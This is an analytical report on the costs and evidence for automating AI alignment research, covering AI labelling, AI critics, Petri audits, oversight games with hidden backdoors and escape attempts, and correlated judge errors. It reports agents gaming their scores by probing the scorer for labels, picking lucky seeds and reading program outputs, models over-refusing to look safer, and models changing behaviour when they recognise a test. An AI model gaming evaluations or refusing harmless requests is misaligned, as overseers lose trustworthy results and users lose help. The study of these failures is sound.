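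Running very large numbers of agents therefore makes most sense where a trustworthy score can pick out the few best results. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, so the shortage of reviewers will probably get worse. Better tools for reviewers would help more than extra agents. In the example, halving the time an expert needs per review would double the number of results the lab could accept.

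### Whether AI work is getting cheaper

Researchers agree that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen in recent years, but they disagree greatly about how fast. If it keeps falling quickly, today's prices may hardly matter.

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could match leading models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the annual drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest drops were the most recent, and Epoch AI is less sure that those will continue.

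Price per token can be a misleading measure of cost, however, because many newer models reason at length before they answer and so use more tokens on the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the most cost-effective models. The paper attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

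Their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's partly because it counts all the tokens and leaves out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The estimate is weakest for software engineering, the benchmark closest to what research agents do, because it has only 21 price observations, compared with 138 for the science questions.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. He estimates the capability of hundreds of models from their benchmark scores and fits this equation to their list prices:

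log(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Almost none of the fall came from price cuts on existing models, which averaged about 7% a year. Buyers got better value mainly when new models launched at prices similar to those of weaker ones. Zhu's main index did not fall from January to July 2026.

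One reason for the gap is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch AI and Gundlach's team track the cheapest ways to reach a given score. This cannot be the full explanation, because when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The periods and performance levels also differ.

The price of a completed task matters most to a lab, and the evidence on it conflicts. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, this estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a given performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu has withdrawn the result for the price per task that he reported in his first version. His revised data cannot show whether that price rose or fell, because they use token counts from the summer of 2026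 for every earlier month. They also include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they do not refute its estimate.

The disagreement makes little difference in the filter example. Agent time and the filter together cost $10 per attempt. If that cost fell by 40%, an accepted result would cost $217.50, and if it fell tenfold, $192.50. In both cases, most of the remaining cost is the expert's time.

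More importantly, labs may not keep buying the same level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. If the cost of the AI work in the example rose from $10 at those rates for a year, an accepted result would cost between $337.50 and $1,087.50, unless the better agents also succeeded more often.

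Some checks will stay the same as models improve. For example, checking whether a program reads a forbidden file will be the same task next year, and a cheap model will probably be able to do it. But if a lab needs a checker about as capable as the agent it checks, falling prices help much less, because the lab must keep paying for something close to the best model.

Redwood Research is more optimistic about the rising bills. It uses tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on work measured by how long it takes skilled people. On tasks so long that the best models succeed only half the time, those models cost roughly 3% as much as a person. This share has not increased as models have improved, so Redwood Research thinks the bills are rising because models now complete longer tasks. Epoch AI similarly notes that harder tasks often need more steps.

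If an agent succeeds in half its attempts, someone still has to check which ones succeeded. A ten-hour task costs $1,500 for a person paid $150 an hour, and an agent at 3% of that costs $45 per attempt. If an expert paid the same rate can check each attempt in an hour, each success costs an average of ($45 + $150) / 0.5 = $390, about a quarter of the cost of hiring the person. If checking takes five hours, each success costs $1,590, which is more than hiring the person.

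### What else the computing could do

The prices so far are what a customer would pay. A lab that runs agents on its own processors also has to consider the opportunity cost, because it could have used those processors to serve paying customers or help train its next model.

This cost depends on whether the processors would otherwise be idle. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the lab spread the up-front cost over five years, operating costs would be about a tenth of the yearly total. Using idle processors for safety research therefore adds very little to the lab's spending. If the processors would otherwise be busy, the lab gives up the value of the work that the research displaces, and Epoch AI says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

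The $4 an hour is a fair measure of this cost if Anthropic could have sold the same model time to a customer. The true cost is lower when Anthropic has spare capacity, and higher if it would otherwise have used the processors to train a model that earned more than the API sales.

Even so, a large lab could afford many agents at the published prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A thousand agents running day and night at $22 an hour would cost about $193 million a year, less than half a percent of that annual spending. At $4 an hour, they would cost $35 million. If a lab runs few safety agents at these prices, the reason is probably something other than cost, such as a lack of people to direct them and check their work.

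But those prices come from small experiments. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took little training. They warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Larger experiments also make computing the main expense. If each attempt needs 64 processors for 48 hours, at $3 per processor-hour, computing costs $9,216 per attempt. If each attempt also takes an hour of expert review and one in five is accepted, an accepted result costs $46,830. Human review makes up less than 2% of that, so an AI reviewer could save almost nothing.

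An expert could spend a second hour on each proposal before the experiment starts. If that raised the share accepted from one in five to one in four, the cost per accepted result would fall to $38,064, including the expert's pay. Chen and colleagues propose training AI forecasters to predict which experiments will work. A good forecaster could save as much without the expert, but to check its predictions, the lab would have to run some of the experiments with poor forecasts.

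## Experiments that replace human judgement with AI judgement

Researchers have tested AI checkers against human ones since at least 2022. They started with simple comparisons that companies used to pay crowdworkers to make, and later moved to code review and safety audits.

### AI labels and human labels

Companies use human preference labels, like those behind InstructGPT, to train a preference model that predicts which of two answers people will choose. They then train the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with AI labels based on 16 written principles.

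In the first stage, a model answered a prompt meant to provoke harmful advice, criticised its own answer according to a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the team trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model received the conversation, a principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The AI label was the probability the feedback model gave to each option, for example 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

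Anthropic used an AI model to make 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the model trained on this mix less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels, which came from an earlier period when workers had often rewarded evasive answers. Workers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal, so better instructions may account for part of the improvement. Still, AI feedback has the advantage that a lab can rewrite a principle much faster than it can collect thousands of new labels. When training with AI feedback went on too long, however, the model also began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts.

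Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). To label a pair of summaries, they gave a model the original Reddit post and both summaries, and asked it to explain which was better. They then measured the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word. The order of the options can affect a model's choice, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. A summary that scored 0.9 in one position and 0.5 in the other would get 0.7.

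Human raters compared the trained models with a baseline model that had received neither kind of feedback:

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and raters who saw both models' summaries side by side split evenly. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters may have favoured them for their length. Adjusting for length lowers the summary figures to 59% and 61%, which is a smaller improvement over the baseline but still leaves the two models about equal.

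Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covers two calls to GPT-4 at 2023 prices, although their own labels came from Google's PaLM 2. The human figure is what Google Cloud's annotation service charged for about 304 words of reading. Neither includes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts or setting up the AI labelling. At those rates, Anthropic's 182,831 comparisons would have cost about $122,000 to label with people and $11,000 with a model. A lab that spends billions on computing can afford either, so speed probably mattered more than the savings.

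The price gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than $0.01 for a label from a model such as GPT-4o. It also describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". Collecting more labels averages out noise, such as a tired annotator's random slips, but collecting more from the same model does not remove any consistent bias that model has.

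In the summary task, the AI labels matched the human choice 78% of the time, while an earlier estimate of how often people agreed with each other on the same dataset was 73–77%. But Lee and colleagues measured the AI's agreement only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, and those were presumably easier. When they averaged 16 of the model's answers per pair, agreement fell to between 73% and 76%, perhaps because the setting that makes a model's answers vary also makes them worse.

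These experiments support using AI labels for tone, helpfulness and obvious harm, where ordinary people can say what they prefer. They are weaker evidence for using AI labels in tasks that require finding mistakes.

### AI critics and human reviewers

Code review is closer to checking research. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on errors in short programs. To make training examples, OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

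CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred the AI's critique to the human one 63% of the time. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the relevant programming library. The researchers think some people could surely have done better than the models.

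CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. A critic that makes more claims will find more real bugs but also report more imaginary ones. A lab can adjust this balance, but the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

In another condition, the human reviewer started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These human-AI teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as those CriticGPT wrote alone, but contained fewer invented bugs. Reviewers often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

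This is good evidence that an AI critic improves human review, but a person still has to review every program. If an AI filter did the first check alone, nobody would delete its false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. The figure was 6% when a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique. This suggests that CriticGPT is useful for choosing which answers a person should recheck. It does not show that a critique makes a reviewer four times as likely to find a problem in a given answer, because CriticGPT had already selected the suspicious answers in the first group.

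### Automated audits with Petri

By 2025, labs were using AI to judge the behaviour of whole models as well as single answers. One tool for this is Petri, which Chen and colleagues used to test the methods their automated researchers found. A person writes a short instruction, such as to test whether the target model will deceive a user to reach a goal. An auditor model invents a situation and talks to the target over many turns. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic designed Petri to pass the most worrying transcripts to people.

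The user chooses a model for each role. An example in *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the tool, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, GPT-5 mini as the target and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, with a limit of 20 turns. Other settings let the auditor return to an earlier point in the conversation, or filter its messages for realism. Realism matters because models may recognise a test and change their behaviour, as IT Brief Australia notes.

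In the first demonstration, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions, or 1,554 conversations at one per pairing. The cost of a run depends mostly on the models chosen and the length of the conversations. Suppose the three models together cost $2 per conversation, and a person paid $150 an hour needs 15 minutes to read a transcript. The AI work then costs about $3,100, and having people read every transcript would cost about another $58,000. If they read only the worst 5%, the AI work and the reading together cost about $6,000.

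Under this arrangement, people check the transcripts the judge flags but may never see the bad ones it passes as harmless. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If a person read 100 of the remaining 1,476, at a cost of $3,750, and found nothing wrong, up to about 3% could still be bad (at 95% confidence), or about 44 conversations. A lab can accept this when looking for common faults, but not when it wants to rule out a rare and dangerous one.

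The choice of auditor also affects the result. According to the documentation of a rival to Petri, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, differences between judges largely cancel out when a lab compares two models, but differences between auditors do not. The tool also uses about 1.7 times fewer tokens per run than Petri, according to the same page. Both claims come from the tool's makers, so they need independent tests.

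Anthropic has used Petri for audits of this kind in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that assesses its own models this way needs a judge that can recognise the faults of its newest model, even if that model is more capable than the judge.

### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a checker loses when it is less capable than the model it checks. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

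- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right without seeing the source text.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model decides what happens.

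The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where H and G are the Houdini's and the Guard's scores in that game. They estimated general ability from a separate public ranking of chatbots and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with it. A gap of 400 points in general ability means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

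At that gap, the fitted lines predict that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so the weak judge adds almost nothing there. Success generally falls as the gap grows.

These figures already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Three steps with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of only 73%. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and used it in their predictions.

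Real oversight may go better or worse than in these experiments. The researchers told the models to deceive, which differs from testing models that have learned to deceive, and people could often see the flaws in the code at a glance. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at hiding the working ones. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the direction of the results suggests that a lab will have to keep upgrading its checkers.

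### Checkers that make the same mistakes

An obvious answer to an unreliable checker is to add another. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of faulty results. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If the misses are correlated, then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate and r is the correlation, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. With r = 0.5, both miss 5.5% of the faults. The second checker catches 45% of what the first one let through, instead of 90%.

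For a larger panel, researchers use the effective number of checkers. The average of n judgements becomes more precise as n grows, but shared errors don't average out. If every pair of checkers has the same correlation r, the panel is as precise as this many independent checkers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten checkers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent checkers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 / r, where r is the correlation, so no panel with a correlation of 0.5 can exceed 2.

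Correlations near this level are common in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per question. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the judges checked product data for online shops.

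| Panel | Checkers | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, main test | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The effective number describes precision. It does not show that two judges could replace the nine, and it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Voting added little accuracy in Kohli's main test, where the panel was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

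Some of these "errors" may be cases where the people were wrong or the sentences were ambiguous. Such problems are less likely on a test with firmer answers, such as the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

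Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this problem grows with capability. Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*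 (2025) reports the same pattern in a separate set of models.

A judge's similarity to the model it grades also biases its scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher scores than their accuracy explained, so excluding a model from judging its own work is not enough to remove the bias.

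Using AI judges from different companies may help less than expected. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one provider and from several. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three strongest judges from different companies was more accurate than that of the larger panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%, because the small models made many more mistakes. A lab may therefore have to choose between accurate judges and independent ones.

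People share errors too, but apparently less. Kohli's effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, and typically 0.1 to 0.3 between those of people. The human range comes from other studies, and even perfect forecasters would share errors on events that nobody could predict, so the true gap may be smaller. If the gap is real, an expert who is no more accurate than an AI checker can still give a better second opinion than another AI.

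### Questions without an answer key

Researchers can measure a checker's accuracy, or whether two checkers share errors, only if they know which judgements are wrong. The experiments with AI labels, critics and panels can therefore show how often AI agrees with people, and at what price, on questions that people have already answered. A lab that wants AI to check new alignment research has to assume that the checker will do as well on questions nobody has answered.

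That assumption can fail even between two sets of known answers. In Hossain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of the general comparisons but only 71% of those about safety. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the safety comparisons, slightly fewer than the average judge. People may also disagree more about safety, which would make the reference answers less reliable. Either way, a lab that had tested its judges only on the general set would have trusted them too much.

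Researchers have two partial ways around the missing answers. One is to plant faults, as OpenAI's contractors did, and count how many the checker finds. But planted faults may differ from natural ones. In OpenAI's study, the inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs annotators had caught, and they were necessarily bugs that a person could think of. The other is to hide information from the judge that the experimenters have, as in the Debate game. This tests whether a weak judge can reach an answer that someone better informed already has, but it cannot test a case where the best-informed person is also mistaken, which is the main worry about research programmes whose results depend on each other.

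Statistical corrections for an AI judge's bias still require trusted human answers. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that such corrections can at most halve the number of trusted answers needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. If a lab would need 1,000 expert-checked answers to evaluate its newest model without an AI judge, it would still need at least 500 with one.

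## Experiments that set automated alignment researchers beside human researchers

In two studies that Anthropic published in April and August 2026, automated alignment researchers and people worked on the same problems and were scored the same way. The automated researchers scored higher in both studies, but the people worked under tighter limits. In the April study they only tuned methods that other researchers had published, and in the August study they never saw how their ideas performed.

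### A weak teacher and a strong student

In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from a weak model's labels, which are often wrong. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face later, when they have to train AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. The weak model stands in for the people. In the worst case, the strong model learns to repeat the weak model's mistakes. But it may already be able to answer many questions better than the weak model, and a good training method would draw out that ability.

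In the April study, Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with about 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which runs from 0 for no improvement over the teacher to 1 for recovering the whole gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. The first trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and the second trains it only on the labels the teacher was confident about. The third uses the student's own untrained judgements, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

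Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Each agent had an isolated workspace, the code for the human-tuned methods and a forum where it could read the others' findings. It could send predictions to a server without limit, and the server returned a score each time.

Several of the successful methods came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior estimate with new evidence. In simplified form, when the teacher prefers answer A,

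P(A is better) = q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r))

where q is the probability that the untrained student gives to A, and r is how often the teacher is right on examples of this kind. Suppose the student gives A only a 30% chance. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the formula gives A a 39% chance, so the method sides with the student. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A gets 79%, and the method sides with the teacher. The method estimates r from signs such as the teacher's confidence. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the trained student to correct them again.

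### From 0.97 to a production model

The human score of 0.23 is a fairly low baseline because the two people adjusted known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked about seven times as many hours. The study did not test what two people could invent in 800 hours.

The agents' 0.97 is also probably somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues concede that, because the agents could ask for a score at any time, the test set in effect became a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The method that scores best on such data usually does so partly by luck.

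The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, where the student had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They adjusted only the methods' settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer on code.

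These are good results for methods that the agents developed on a different task, and luck on the original test questions cannot explain them. But the two methods gave very different results on code, so a lab would have to test each method again before using it on a new task.

The trial on Anthropic's production system, which gained half a point, used the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method can fail if the student has no preference between the labels. In that case q is 0.5 and the formula gives r, so the method repeats the teacher's label with the teacher's reliability. Wen and colleagues describe a similar problem on the production data, where the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and they think it might have shown stronger preferences if it could reason first.

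In its public summary, Anthropic calls the method it tried in production the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may do better or worse in production. In the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, The Decoder said that the results then "vanished in production", but one trial of one method is not enough to support that claim.

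### Shortcuts the researchers did not foresee

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the result. Some trained the same model many times with different random seeds (the numbers that make each run slightly different) and kept the version that happened to score highest. Others altered their predictions and worked out correct labels from how the score changed.

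Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. A standard check for overfitting would have missed some of them, because several shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on test questions from a different source. The team therefore developed methods only on the chat task, where shortcuts were harder to find, and used maths and coding only to test whether the methods transferred. A method developed on the chat task and applied unchanged to maths was very unlikely to rely on quirks of the maths data.

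### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, moved from a stand-in problem to ten faults that real chatbots have. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, revealing private information and answering confidently when unsure. The target models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and for each fault the researchers picked the one with the most room to improve.

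Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, which ruled out some of the tricks from April.

Each method came with a frozen paper covering its reasoning, data, loss function and settings. Chen and colleagues wanted these papers because the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. The AI monitor approved only the exact code it had read, so any edit needed a new approval.

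According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the untrained model in nearly all the Petri audits.

Petri is the cleanest of these tests, because the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to audit but used Petri to choose nothing. For two faults they also audited methods from further down the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each. The scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

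| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Mid-ranked methods on the leaderboard already achieved most of the improvement, and on deception the winner did no better than one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop measuring anything useful once a model does well enough on them, that the small models may already be about as safe as they can get, or that the gains may continue too slowly to show up in a comparison of four methods. In any case, a large lead on the benchmarks may correspond to a small difference in safety, or none. This also applies to the comparison with human researchers, which used benchmark scores.

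### One attempt against 150

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training objective, the data and how to produce that data. A second expert reviewed each proposal. Anthropic's team then implemented it, trained the model with three random seeds and scored the result.

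The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. A team of agents scored about 150 methods over 48 hours, so at an even pace it would have tried about 20 in the first 6.4 hours.

On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero or failed the test of general ability, but the scoring rule is harsh on first attempts. Because the score is a geometric mean, an idea that greatly improves three benchmarks and slightly worsens a fourth gets zero. An agent in that position could see its result on each benchmark and fix the weak one, but the human researchers had no chance to do this.

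The proposals on deception show how much this could matter. The best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, which taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. The human proposal included similar safeguards and described its training settings as "starting values to tune", but the rules allowed no second round.

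Anthropic illustrates this result with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% is the average final result of the agents' searches, and the 20% is the average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That proposal therefore closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether "20% better" means percentage points or a relative improvement. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* repeats only the contrast between 85% and 20%, and presents the 20% as what ordinary human work achieves.

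The best of many noisy scores is also biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues point out. The size of this bias can be roughly estimated. A model that answers 70% of 200 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the model started at 40%, that is 5.4% of the gap between its starting score and a perfect one. Averaging four such benchmarks reduces the error to about 2.7% of the gap. The best of 150 equally good methods would, on average, appear about 2.6 standard errors better than it is, or 7% of the gap. The real methods differed in quality, so the bias was probably smaller. It is too small to explain the agents' lead on deception, though it could explain a narrow lead elsewhere. The best human score was much less biased, since people proposed only about four ideas per fault.

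The 28 researchers may not have been the strongest available either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading labs may have better incentives, more resources and more time. Based on the result, Chen and colleagues argue that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

### A cost the capability check let through

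To check that a method had not damaged the model's general abilities, the researchers used questions on college-level knowledge, school maths problems and 200 prompts where a program can check whether the model followed the instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

On 200 prompts, each score's interval extends about six points either way, so two intervals separate only when the scores are roughly 12 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at 11 to 13 points. Every method passed, although instruction-following scores fell on all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. On one fault, the maths score also fell by 10 points.

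Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten together are hard to dismiss. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. That figure is approximate because the results share the same prompts and only five target models, so they are not fully independent. Still, it is much more likely than not that these methods make small models worse at following instructions. Detecting a five-point drop under the same rule would require around 1,150 prompts.

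Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that their check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. But the public announcement, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), describes fixes that worked "without degrading capabilities".

A long search also tends to push against whatever limit the researchers set. In a further experiment, two teams of twelve agents spent a week improving models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on ten kinds of harm at once. The score was

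score = (number of harms reduced / 10) × geometric mean of the closed fractions for those harms

so a method that closed half the gap on one harm and did nothing for the rest would get only 5%. A model can look safer on all ten by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers also rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original.

On the smaller model, the best method that passed scored about 22%, while the best rejected method scored 48%. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved the model refusing too many requests. On the larger model, the winning method scored 39% and passed this check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Without the rule, the agents would have reported much higher scores for a less useful model.

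### Whether human direction helps

In April, human direction seemed to help, since agents given their own vague starting points outperformed agents without them. For example, one agent got a suggestion to use tools for examining the inside of a model, and another got a suggestion to consider giving some training examples more weight.

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, agents rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of the idea. Agents also did much worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible did not work. These lessons come from development runs, so they are less certain than the main results.

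In the August study, Chen and colleagues tested specific ideas from human experts by starting 30 new runs, each from one human proposal. The agent had to implement the proposal faithfully first, and could then change it or abandon it for something better. In another 30 runs, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

This is the closest either study comes to giving the human ideas as many attempts as the agents' ideas. Once an agent could revise an idea, it made little difference whether a person or an agent had proposed it. That suggests the agents won the original comparison mostly through repeated testing. The result doesn't show whether people would have kept up if they could have tested and revised their own ideas.

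The researchers also tested whether giving agents different human ideas would help, as varied starting points had in April. They ran three kinds of team seven times each on jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training). One kind had no human idea, one shared a single idea among five agents, and one gave each agent a different idea. The teams without human ideas did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

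To measure variety, the researchers sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

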